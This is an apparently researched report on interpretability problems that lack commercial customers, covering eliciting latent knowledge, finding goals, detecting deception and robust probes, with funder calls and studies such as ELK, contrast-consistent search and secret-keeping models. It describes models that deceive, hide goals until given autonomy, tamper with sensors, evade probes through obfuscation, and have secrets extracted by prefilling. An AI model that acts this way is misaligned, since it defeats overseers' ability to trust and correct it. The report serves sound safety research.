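# AI interpretability problems that matter for safety but have no commercial customer

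## What are these problems, and what would count as a customer?

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal computation. Developers (the companies that train frontier models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) choose how a model learns, but nobody writes the program that training produces. The model's own text may not accurately describe its computation either. Philanthropic funders have backed the field partly because it might solve safety problems that no company seemed likely to pay for. Four of those problems are getting a model to report what it knows, finding its goals and plans, detecting deception from its internal activity, and keeping those detectors reliable when the model is under pressure to defeat them.

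Some interpretability work has paying customers. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, helped the Japanese internet company Rakuten build a detector to catch names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in its customers' chatbot messages before the messages went to outside model providers (*How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*). A small model with public weights, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message alongside the main model, and a classifier uses the small model's internal numbers to label each piece of text. In Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, the classifier scored 96% on F1, a measure that combines the share of true cases caught with the share of flags that are correct. The same small model scored 51% when prompted to find the personal data. Larger models did about as well as the classifier when prompted, but cost 10 to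 500 times as much.

No company outside AI development appears to have announced an order for a different test, one that checks whether a model that gives a false answer internally represents that answer as false. The technique would be much the same, so the buyer's situation must explain why no orders have been announced.

### Activations, representations and access

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module brings in information from other tokens, a second module transforms what is there, and both add their results to the running list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, express this as a sum:

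h after layer ℓ = the token's starting list + everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added

A model's activations are the numbers it computes in this way while processing an input. They change with every input, whereas the model's weights stay fixed after training.

A representation is a pattern in the activations that stands for something, such as a fact, a goal or a planned step. A single number seldom does this alone, because each number tends to respond to several unrelated things. So researchers look for directions, which are fixed combinations of many numbers that rise when a concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

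White-box methods read a model's internals, while black-box methods use only its inputs, outputs and written reasoning. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines full white-box access to include the weights, the activations and the ability to train the model further. Outputs alone don't always show whether a model is lying. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so the same denial was a lie from that model and the truth from the other.

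The typical holder of white-box access is the model's owner, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), while a business that deploys someone else's model typically has the logs and prompts but not the weights. Rakuten's detector avoids this obstacle by reading a separate model. This works for personal data, because a phone number is in the message, where any model can find it, but it would not reveal what the main model takes to be true.

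### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as whether a statement is false. The most common kind is linear:

p = σ(w·h + b)

h is the list of activations at one layer and one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the property is present. To train the probe, a researcher records the model's activations on labeled examples and, without changing the model, adjusts w and b until p is high for the positive examples and low for the negative ones.

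Suppose h had two entries instead of several thousand, and training a probe for false statements had produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A statement with activations (2, 1) gives 2×2 − 1×1 − 1 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. A second statement, with activations (0.5, 1), gives 2×0.5 − 1×1 − 1 = −1, and σ(−1) is about 0.27. An alarm threshold of 0.5 flags only the first statement, while a threshold of 0.25 flags both. If the second statement is false, lowering the threshold improves recall, the share of target cases that a detector catches. If it is true, lowering the threshold worsens the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a detector wrongly flags.

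### Reading a property and using it

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Early work largely assumed that it does, as Belinkov (2021) pointed out in *Probing Classifiers*. In the example, suppose that the model's later layers use only the second number. Raising the first number of the (0.5, 1) statement to 2 then lifts the probe's score from 0.27 to 0.88 but doesn't change what the model writes.

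This can happen in real models for ordinary reasons. Activations contain information left over from earlier processing, and a probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property in the training examples. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties their task did not require. A flexible enough probe can also learn to compute the property itself. *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for technical AI safety proposals from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), warned applicants that probes often recover features a model never explicitly learned to represent. An easy check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well, its original score reflects the probe's own capacity more than the model's representations.

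Showing use takes an intervention. One method subtracts from h the part that lies along w:

h′ = h − ((h·w)/(w·w)) w

For the activations (2, 1), h·w is 3 and w·w is 5, so h′ is (0.8, 1.6). The probe's score falls to 0.27, as it would for any input after this subtraction, and the researcher then checks whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the model may also hold the information somewhere else. If it does, the subtraction may have disturbed something besides that information. Here it also moved the second number from 1 to 1.6, which would affect a model that reads only that number. Researchers can instead copy the part along w from one input's activations into another's and see whether the output changes to match.

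Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the direction that best detects a concept in a model's activations is also the best one for changing the model's behaviour. In three open models from different families, they built a range of directions for truthfulness and for sentiment, then measured how well each direction detected the concept and how strongly adding it to the activations changed behaviour. They held the side effect on unrelated text constant, so that no direction could score higher by disturbing the model more. The best direction for detection differed from the best direction for changing behaviour in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Good detection directions tilt to cancel out unrelated variation among the examples, while good steering directions stay closer to the straight line between the average positive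 and the average negative example. Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions by formula, so the result may not hold for probes trained step by step.

Reading information from a model's internals may be enough for a simple alarm, and Barez and colleagues accept probes for detection on that basis. A claim about what a model knows also needs evidence that the model uses the information, because latent knowledge means information that a model has and uses but does not report.

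### The four problems and how they connect

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report information it has. This is hard when people do not know the answer themselves, because they cannot tell a truthful report from one that is false but convincing.

Finding goals and plans means using a model's internals to identify the outcome it is working towards and the steps it has prepared. Good behaviour in testing may be consistent with several different goals, which lead to different behaviour only once the model has more freedom.

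Deception is output meant to make someone believe something the model itself represents as false. A white-box detector is designed to identify it from the model's activations. Fact-checking the output is not a substitute, because it would also flag honest mistakes.

Robustness means that a detector keeps working even when training, prompts or the model's own efforts make detection harder. The detector must withstand obfuscation, a change in the activations that lowers a probe's score while the behaviour it should catch continues.

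A deception detector depends on progress with latent knowledge, because someone has to establish what the model believes before calling its statement a lie. It also depends on progress in finding the model's goals. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that separating strategic deception from simpler behaviour, such as a trained reflex, requires claims about a model's beliefs and aims. Role-play makes the distinction harder still. Hollinsworth and colleagues set aside intent and look only for statements that the model believes to be false, which makes labelling easier but still requires establishing belief. That requirement is circular because, as *Did you lie?* (2026) notes, proving that a model believes the opposite of its statement is already a kind of lie detection. Every detector must also be robust, whether its target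 is a belief, a goal or a lie. A probe that works only when nothing is acting to defeat it would fail in the cases that worry safety researchers most.

### Who could pay

"Customer" can mean several things, and four kinds of payer need separating.

- An outside customer is a buyer, other than a developer, that pays for an interpretability product or service. Rakuten is one.
- A developer can buy an outside service, paying another firm to examine or monitor its models. Investment is different: Goodfire lists Anthropic among its investors, but buying shares in a company is not buying a test from it.
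- In-house use is a developer's own spending on interpretability for its own models, with no sale involved. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda all worked at Google DeepMind when they wrote their analysis of deception detectors.
- Philanthropy and government pay for research without taking delivery of a product. Open Philanthropy's call is an example, and so is The Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million that also draws on industry and venture capital.

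Developers may have commercial reasons to work on these problems even when outside customers do not. A bank that rents a model, for example, typically cannot read its activations, and if a test found that the model was concealing something, the bank could not retrain it. Its main remedy would be to change supplier. The developer holds the weights, can retrain the model or hold back its release, and takes much of the blame after an incident, so it has reasons to order a test that the bank would not. If the developer builds the test itself, the work has a commercial motive but does not appear in market figures, because nothing is sold.

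### Why economists would expect a gap

Much of the benefit of catching a deceptive model would go to people who never bought anything from its developer. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applies a standard argument from product-safety economics to AI. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to people who are not their customers, such as pedestrians who could be injured by a faulty self-driving car. Rival developers can also use a reliable detection method once it is published, without having paid for the research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes joint safety research as "essentially a public good", meaning that people benefit whether or not they contribute, and cites spillovers and large upfront costs as the usual reasons for public grants.

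Private actors also have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Unlike leaked phone numbers, which are a familiar loss with a known owner, a model that conceals a goal until it has more autonomy would cause a loss that most buyers have never suffered and cannot price.

Buyers would also struggle to check what they had bought. Rakuten can read a sample of messages to see whether the detector missed an address. But Smith and colleagues argue that properly evaluating a deception detector requires examples confidently labelled as deceptive or honest, which researchers do not yet have. Sellers of useless and good detectors could therefore show a buyer similar results, so a cautious buyer would pay little for either.

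AI providers can underinvest in safety even when the failures are ordinary ones that directly hurt paying customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use chatbots. The firms bear the cost of accidents, and the provider profits from safer models only through the access fees it can negotiate. To illustrate with invented numbers, if an improvement is worth $10 million to the firms and the provider can negotiate 40% of that, it has no reason to spend more than $4 million on the improvement, although any cost below $10 million would leave the provider and the firms better off as a group. The model leaves out catastrophic risks, where much of the loss would fall on people who take no part in the negotiation.

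These arguments predict some spending, but too little. In Tsoy's model, competition even pushes the downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Deception also differs from the pedestrian example because the developer is one of the potential victims. A model that hides its goals is likely to hide them from its developer before anyone else, which gives the developer a private reason to pay.

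## Which problems did philanthropic funders name, and what did they pay for?

If companies underinvest in this research, charitable funders have a reason to fund it, but they may have had other reasons. Four calls for proposals, published between 2021 and 2026, describe what the funders wanted and why. Two came from Open Philanthropy, one from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, and one from Schmidt Sciences, a research funder founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

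### The 2021 call

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy offered up to $1 million per project, over at most two years, for alignment research on deep learning systems. Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead, who ran the call for proposals, worried about AI systems that acquire undesirable objectives and then behave well in training because good behaviour gets them deployed. The call covered measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful and honest AI.

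Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, wrote the interpretability direction, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published as *Interpretability*. Olah wanted research that would turn a trained network's weights into algorithms a person can read, so that auditors could check a model much as engineers check ordinary code. The methods had to be able to find algorithms nobody had anticipated. The field was far from this goal. The largest circuit researchers had reverse-engineered had about 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than the language models of the time. In the best-understood whole network, an image classifier, they had worked out about 30% of the neurons.

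Within this programme, Olah listed some questions of particular interest for safety. One was whether a model deliberately deceives its users. In the weaker version, the model internally represents a statement as false and produces it anyway. In the stronger version, it also represents another participant in the conversation, whom it aims to persuade. Another question, which is the latent knowledge problem though Olah did not call it that, was how language models store facts. Understanding this might let people use a model's knowledge without relying on the model to be truthful. Olah addressed goals less directly, through mesa-optimization, in which a trained model itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, possibly not the one its developers trained it for. Olah suggested that understanding how models learn from examples in a prompt could let researchers either rule this out or recognise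 it.

Owain Evans also discussed latent knowledge in his research direction on honesty. He called a system truthful if it avoids false statements and honest if it asserts only what it believes. A system that believes the Earth is flat, but says it is round to do better on a science quiz, is truthful but dishonest. It is unclear what "believes" means here. Evans asked whether a model knows that the answer to a question is yes if it can predict that a scientist would say yes and a layperson no. Most of the suggested projects relied on training and testing models, not on reading their internals. One project, which Evans took from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, was to train a translation model to answer honestly about German and Spanish, then check whether it was also honest about French.

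In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, Christiano raised the problem of a model that adapts to a detector. He accepted that models could eventually hide their cognition, but thought this might be extremely hard and that careful researchers would probably see it happening. Olah had not asked how a detector would keep working on such a model, and Evans's discussion of robustness concerned models that people try to trip up.

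The call led to $16.6 million in grants, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022). Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funding partner, names 24 recipients but does not say how much went to each research direction. Six of them, all at universities, worked on interpretability, and eight worked on truthful and honest AI. One of the six was Yonatan Belinkov, whose review of probing had warned against assuming that a model uses the information a probe finds in it.

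### The 2025 call

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) was larger and more practical. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, and could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. The request listed 21 research areas in five clusters, including a cluster of seven on model transparency.

None of the 21 areas is specifically about latent knowledge or goal representations. Goals appear most directly under "black-box LLM psychology", where one question is whether models have stable values, goals or preferences across different inputs. Researchers were to answer it by studying the models' behaviour. The closest topic to latent knowledge is probes that track whether statements are true, which were of interest as part of "activation monitoring". Open Philanthropy warned that its list leaned towards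 areas its evaluators knew, so it did not necessarily think a missing problem was unimportant.

Activation monitoring was the area closest to deception detection. Researchers had used probes to catch jailbroken answers, falsehoods, code that tampers with tests, and harmful answers set off by a planted trigger. But as far as Open Philanthropy knew, these methods had "not yet demonstrated usefulness for realistic oversight applications". It left activation monitoring off its list of eight favourite areas.

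The criteria for applicants fit that assessment. Every proposal had to compare its probe with a strong alternative. Where researchers had plenty of labelled examples, the alternative was to fine-tune the monitored model as a classifier on the same labels. Where labels were scarce, it might be a model with a suitable prompt. The probe did not have to outperform the alternative. In a hypothetical example, a text monitor catches 80 of 100 lies and a probe catches 60, including 15 that the text monitor missed. Together they catch 95, although their false alarms also add up.

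Open Philanthropy preferred probes that detect something about a model's output to probes that classify its input. A model can read a false sentence without endorsing it, so a probe that recognises false sentences may not detect when the model is about to assert one. Open Philanthropy also wanted probes that keep high recall on unfamiliar kinds of data. It asked for tests of probes trained on examples that the monitored model did not produce, because examples of bad behaviour may be much easier to create than to collect.

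Lie detection was of special interest, on the argument that an accurate detector would make it possible to detect many other kinds of bad action. But the target was whether statements were true or false, which includes honest mistakes as well as deception. One suggested project focused more closely on deception. Researchers would collect varied datasets, including cases of models doubling down on false statements and records of deception games, and test whether a probe trained on a few of the datasets works on the rest.

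Another suggested project would test the probe's robustness by having a red team search for cases it misclassifies. The researchers would then refine the probe and repeat the process to see whether the red team ever ran out of examples. This would test for inputs that fool the probe on a fixed model, but not for obfuscation that arises through training.

A broader area, applications of white-box techniques, did make the list of favourites. Open Philanthropy again insisted on comparison with the best black-box methods, and the earlier comparisons it cited were discouraging. Durmus and colleagues had tried to reduce bias by adjusting a model's internal features and did no better than with careful prompting. Wu and Hilton had found that a black-box sampling method estimated the probability of rare outputs better than a method that models the activations. Open Philanthropy expected current interpretability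 techniques to fail at many of the goals it set, and was willing to fund research into why they fail, which few customers would pay for.

### The Alignment Project and Schmidt Sciences

The Alignment Project put lie detection at the top of its interpretability list and asked more specific questions about it than Open Philanthropy had. One was how lie detectors weaken when developers train models against them. Developers could do this deliberately, to make models honest, or accidentally, when information from the monitor leaks into training. Another was whether there are "universal lying mechanisms" that an advanced system must use to deceive people. If there are, a detector aimed at them would be much harder to evade.

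The list also includes the difficulty of locating a model's beliefs. A researcher looking for them may instead find what the model thinks the user believes. The two often match in ordinary conversation, but they differ when the model successfully lies to the user. A probe that tracked what the model thinks the user believes would then label the lie as true.

The Alignment Project's list of interpretability problems does not include goals under any name. The closest item is whether an AI system holds enough information for researchers to construct the contexts in which it might behave maliciously. The fund has separate lists for other research areas, so it may cover goals there. Its interpretability list is weaker evidence of what philanthropists thought was missing, because not all of the fund's money is philanthropic.

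Schmidt Sciences narrowed its 2026 call to deception. It offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects lasting one to three years, with proposals due on May 26, 2026. It described the programme as a pilot that could lead to a much larger investment. It defined deceptive behaviour as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true, or as the best action. Its examples went beyond known falsehoods to include selective omission, misleading levels of confidence, agreeing with the user instead of being truthful, and tampering with evidence.

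Schmidt Sciences rated probes more highly than Open Philanthropy had a year earlier. It called supervised probing the best current method for detecting such behaviour, though it acknowledged that no universal detector exists. It also sought tools that outperform methods without access to the weights, whereas Open Philanthropy had required only a comparison with such methods.

The other three problems were eligible to the extent that work on them helped with this one. Schmidt Sciences mentioned training models to report their intentions, goals and preferences as a way to make outputs easier to monitor. It excluded work on adversarial robustness and general-purpose auditing unless applicants also evaluated how it affected monitoring, steering or assessing deceptive behaviour.

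| Call | Latent knowledge | Goals and plans | Deception | Robust detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 | Under other names: stored facts, honesty | In part: mesa-optimization | Named | Omitted |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Under another name: truth probes | Under another name: black-box psychology | Named, as lie detection | In part: red-teaming of probes |
| The Alignment Project, interpretability list | Within lie detection | Omitted | Named, as lie detection | Named |
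| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Within deception | In part: models reporting their goals | Named | Only where tied to deception |

Deception is the only problem that appears in all four calls. Models' goals have the weakest support, and the 2025 call assigned them to researchers who study behaviour.

### How much money there was

Funders also give money outside their calls for proposals. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, and that it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

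These totals do not show how much money went to interpretability. They combine three kinds of work, and only technical safety would normally include interpretability. They also count commitments, which can cover several years of a grantee's spending. A single grant can make up much of a total. The $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, is nearly as much as the 2024 total.

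If Open Philanthropy had spent exactly $40 million on the 2025 call and divided it evenly among the 21 areas, the seven transparency areas would have received about $13 million, or 4% of that year's commitments. This is a rough guess, and the real figure could be far from it, since nothing required an even split and Open Philanthropy also made grants outside the call.

The call closed to regular applications on April 15, 2025, and to late ones on July 15. Since then, Coefficient Giving has put more of its effort into starting organisations. In a recruitment post in spring 2026, one of its grantmakers explained that some critical gaps had attracted no good applications, so it had begun choosing a gap and then headhunting a founder to fill it. This takes much more staff time per dollar, and the grantmaker wrote that the change had forced them to close a request for proposals. Coefficient Giving's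 *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which had a deadline of January 25, 2026, fits the timing better than the technical call, which had already ended and was probably not the one meant.

The post's examples of projects that need founders were a scorecard for AI companies, better monitoring of models' written reasoning, technology to verify agreements, and more specialised outside auditors. Auditors might use interpretability, but none of the examples is an interpretability project as such. According to the post, grants are limited by staff, not money. One commenter doubted this and named five existing organisations that they said could make good use of more money. The grantmaker replied that an organisation may be able to use more money but still fall below the bar for another grant, or be waiting for someone to evaluate it.

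### Did funders act because nobody else would pay?

The description of interpretability problems as lacking commercial customers is mostly a later reading. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call has one explicitly commercial criterion, "Beyond the commercial frontier", but it belongs to a research area called externalizing reasoning. In that area, Open Philanthropy wanted models trained to be weak when they answer immediately and much stronger when they reason at length in writing, so that less of their thinking happens where nobody can read it. Applicants had to go further in this direction than commercial researchers already had reason to go. Companies were already building reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, because writing out the reasoning improves performance. The criterion therefore directed charitable money to work beyond what already had customers. It also concerns written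 reasoning, which a monitor can read without access to activations.

In both of its calls, Open Philanthropy's general reasons were about danger. In 2025 it wrote that AI agents near human level might develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users, and that the safety techniques that work on such agents might fail on more capable successors. In 2021, Bergal and Beckstead also made an economic argument, writing that there may be economic and military incentives to deploy systems that may have undesirable objectives if those systems are cheaper or quicker to build. This is a reason to expect unsafe deployment, but it doesn't address whether anyone would buy a tool to inspect the systems. Olah thought that fully understanding one modern network might make society "much more willing to invest" in reverse engineering, which suggests that the obstacle was partly a lack of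 proof that it could work.

Both calls were meant to exclude problems that developers would fix anyway, which is closer to the neglect argument. Olah set aside safety failures that are easy to anticipate or observe, because testing would catch them and human feedback would probably fix them. In the area on jailbreaks, Open Philanthropy excluded hallucinations and plain mistakes, which it expected to fade as developers made their models more capable. However, a developer that is frightened enough of a problem may still pay for work on it, even if ordinary development will not fix it.

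Schmidt Sciences came close to making a commercial case for this research. Its leading example of deception was a model that knowingly gives users misleading or harmful advice, and it asked whether better detection could make new uses of AI possible. Customers might well pay for both the detection and the new uses. But Schmidt Sciences invited proposals from universities, national laboratories, institutes and nonprofits, and did not mention companies.

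In 2026, Coefficient Giving made the plainest statement about markets in *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to found AI safety organisations. It wanted founders who would pursue "social good that the markets won't provide on their own", and compared the institutions it hoped for to aviation's incident investigators and finance's independent auditors. This statement came five years after the first interpretability call and was about AI safety in general. Coefficient Giving also qualified it in *Build something important*, the introduction to its list of wanted initiatives, where it noted that people may already be working on a listed idea and that existing teams can apply for the money too.

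## Can we get a model to tell us what it knows?

The funders' calls mostly used other names for latent knowledge. The problem's usual name comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu published in December 2021, two months after Open Philanthropy's first call. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's research organisation, and explained the problem using an imaginary vault.

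### The diamond and the camera

An AI system guards a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and actuators. Its prediction model takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system runs many sequences through this model and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best.

Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. One sequence might swap the diamond for a convincing fake. Another might tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. The footage would look perfect in both cases. But to predict that footage correctly, the prediction model must have computed what would happen to the diamond or the camera. The model therefore has information that people need but that its output doesn't include.

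Christiano and colleagues thought it sensible to install extra cameras, but worried that a sufficiently sophisticated system could find plans that fool every camera. They wanted to question the prediction model directly, so they imagined giving it a second output, called the reporter, that would use the model's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

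People can't label the training cases that matter most, because those cases fool them. The natural plan is to train the reporter on simple cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can easily spot and label any tampering, and hope that it stays honest on harder ones.

### Why two different reporters earn the same score

This training could produce a direct translator, which puts what the prediction model has worked out into human terms. It could also produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions. Suppose people label 1,000 simple cases, and the system later finds 20 plans that involve tampering nobody can see:

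| Case | Number | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays in place | 900 | Present | Present | Present |
| Open theft | 60 | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Theft with clumsy tampering | 40 | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Theft with invisible tampering | 20 | None | Gone | Present |

Suppose also that each reporter gives its answer a probability of 99%. A standard training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, so both reporters have a loss of −ln(0.99), or about 0.010, on every labelled case. Training selects only for low loss, so the labels don't favour the translator over the simulator. The reporters disagree only in the last row, where there are no labels and the simulator is always wrong.

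Labelling mistakes can give the simulator a lower loss than the translator. If people miss the tampering in 5 of the 40 clumsy cases and label the diamond as present, the simulator makes the same five mistakes and its loss stays at 0.010. The translator gives each of those five labels a probability of only 1%, so its average loss rises to about 0.033. The simulator would also approve any plan that fools people, so the vault's search would be as likely to choose tampering as before.

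Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to get better labels. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the case, since the operator knows what really happened. But a simulator could get these cases right by modelling a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a person might think of, and it would still miss tricks that rely on physics no human understands. AI assistants could perhaps teach people the physics, but this might take far more computation than training the prediction model, and Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that adds little computation. People could also adopt whatever picture of the world predicts the footage best, but in the worst case that picture contains nothing they would recognise as a diamond.

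"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" focuses on the worst case, out of concern that methods that work on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards with little warning. It rejects a proposal if there is a plausible case in which the model understands a question, knows the answer, and still gets it clearly wrong. Its main test case assumes that the model reasons over a tidy network of probabilities. The paper admits that no real model does this, but argues that it would probably be no easier to get honest answers from a messier model. That is a fair reply if a method has to work on any model, but a failure on paper is little evidence of how often the method would fail on current models. Most later work has been experimental, and so has tested existing models.

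### Searching for truth without labels

If human labels cause the trouble, one remedy is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used logic instead. A question such as "Are cats mammals?" gives two statements, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and exactly one of them is true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from the "Yes" statement, and does the same for "No", so that the probe doesn't simply learn to recognise the last word. The probe then estimates p(yes), the probability that the "Yes" statement is true, and p(no), the probability that the "No" statement is true. Its training loss is the sum of two parts:

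consistency loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence loss = min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the confidence loss penalises that. If p(yes) is 0.9 and p(no) is 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If both probabilities are 0.5, the total is 0.25.

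Across ten datasets and five models, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for bias towards one answer, and probes trained with labels averaged 83.7%. A more relevant test began the prompt with wrongly answered questions to induce more wrong answers. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence that a probe can stay accurate when a model's answers get worse comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

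*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, a probe can output p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The consistency loss is then [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 and the confidence loss is min{1, 0}² = 0. No probe can score better, even though this one's outputs don't depend on which answer is correct.

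The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half the probes gave Alice's answers about companies but were accurate on other topics.

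The Alice experiments raise the human simulator problem again, because a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, and a consistency test may find either. Farquhar and colleagues expected more elaborate consistency tests to have the same problem, since a capable model would benefit from representing what many different people believe. They acknowledged that the film review results might have a simpler explanation, that the probe only checked whether two sentiment words in the prompt matched. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which builds on contrast-consistent search, accepts their point that the feature a probe finds may not be knowledge.

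### Quirky models

The next step was to build models whose true and false answers researchers know in advance. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". For addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, the model accepts only the true sum with its first digit raised by one, so it accepts 78 for 23 + 45 instead of 68. They fine-tuned each of eight base models on each of 12 datasets, which produced 96 quirky models.

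Their hardest test resembles the vault. They trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, in Alice's contexts only, and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's contexts. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true example above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. The floor was 0.53, from probes trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling was 0.87, from probes trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method scored 0.79:

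share of the gap recovered = (0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

The exact figure, before rounding the scores, is 75%. Without the move from easy to hard questions, the best method recovered 89%.

Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. Contrast-consistent search was supposed to have the advantage of learning from questions nobody can label, but here those questions made it worse. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on everything, including Bob's hard questions.

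Mallen and colleagues also tried a method that detects anomalies instead of extracting an answer. It learns what the probes' readings look like when Alice answers easy questions, and flags any case where they look unusual. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of up to 0.95, without having seen any of Bob's errors. In the vault example, this kind of alarm might be enough, because people could reject a suspicious plan without knowing what was wrong with it.

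Compared with the misleading prompts, quirky models are much better evidence that a model can keep the truth in readable form while it outputs something else. They are still an easier case than the vault. Fine-tuning planted Bob's errors, which follow simple rules. Mallen and colleagues also needed the right answers to score their probes, so, as they recognised, they could not experiment on questions that defeat human experts. On the questions they could use, a probe that tracked what a well-informed person would answer would have scored the same as one that tracked the truth.

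### Models trained to keep a secret

A model might deny that it knows something, rather than give a wrong answer. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They added two more kinds of secret in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). One model follows an instruction in its prompt written in Base64, an encoding that people can't read at a glance, but refuses to reveal the instruction. The other gives advice that fits the user's gender, which it inferred during training, but denies knowing the gender. The methods they tested are meant to recover the secret itself, while lie-detection probes only flag false statements.

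A smaller language model served as the auditor. It received the output of one method at a time and had one attempt to guess the word or the gender, and five to guess the instruction. One white-box method, the logit lens, converts the activations in a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Another uses a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into many features that people can often interpret, with only a few active at once. The best methods were black-box. In prefilling, the researcher writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. A variant has the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep the secret may not apply.

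When the prompts asked for the secret directly, these two black-box methods succeeded over 90% of the time on the instruction and the gender. The white-box methods also beat simple guessing from the replies, but by a smaller margin. Cywiński and colleagues explained that a model can refuse a question without thinking of the secret, and then the activations don't contain it. White-box methods helped more on ordinary prompts, where the model had to use its secret to reply. Almost nothing worked on Taboo with direct prompts, because training had suppressed the particular English word, but asking for it in another language helped.

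An earlier draft reported much better white-box results for Taboo. The Taboo and gender models in that draft were trained without any unrelated conversations, which biased their activations towards the secret all the time. Cywiński and colleagues fixed this by mixing in ten unrelated examples for every relevant one. Other experiments with planted knowledge could have the same flaw, since planting knowledge may leave traces that learning it in ordinary training would not.

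These secrets are short, and a person would recognise each one immediately. Cywiński and colleagues also admitted that an ordinary conversation of several turns might uncover them. Unlike a model that guards a secret, the vault's reporter fails because nobody could train it on the right answers. If a researcher began a human simulator's reply with "The truth is:", the simulator would probably continue with whatever a person would believe.

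### Asking questions about activations

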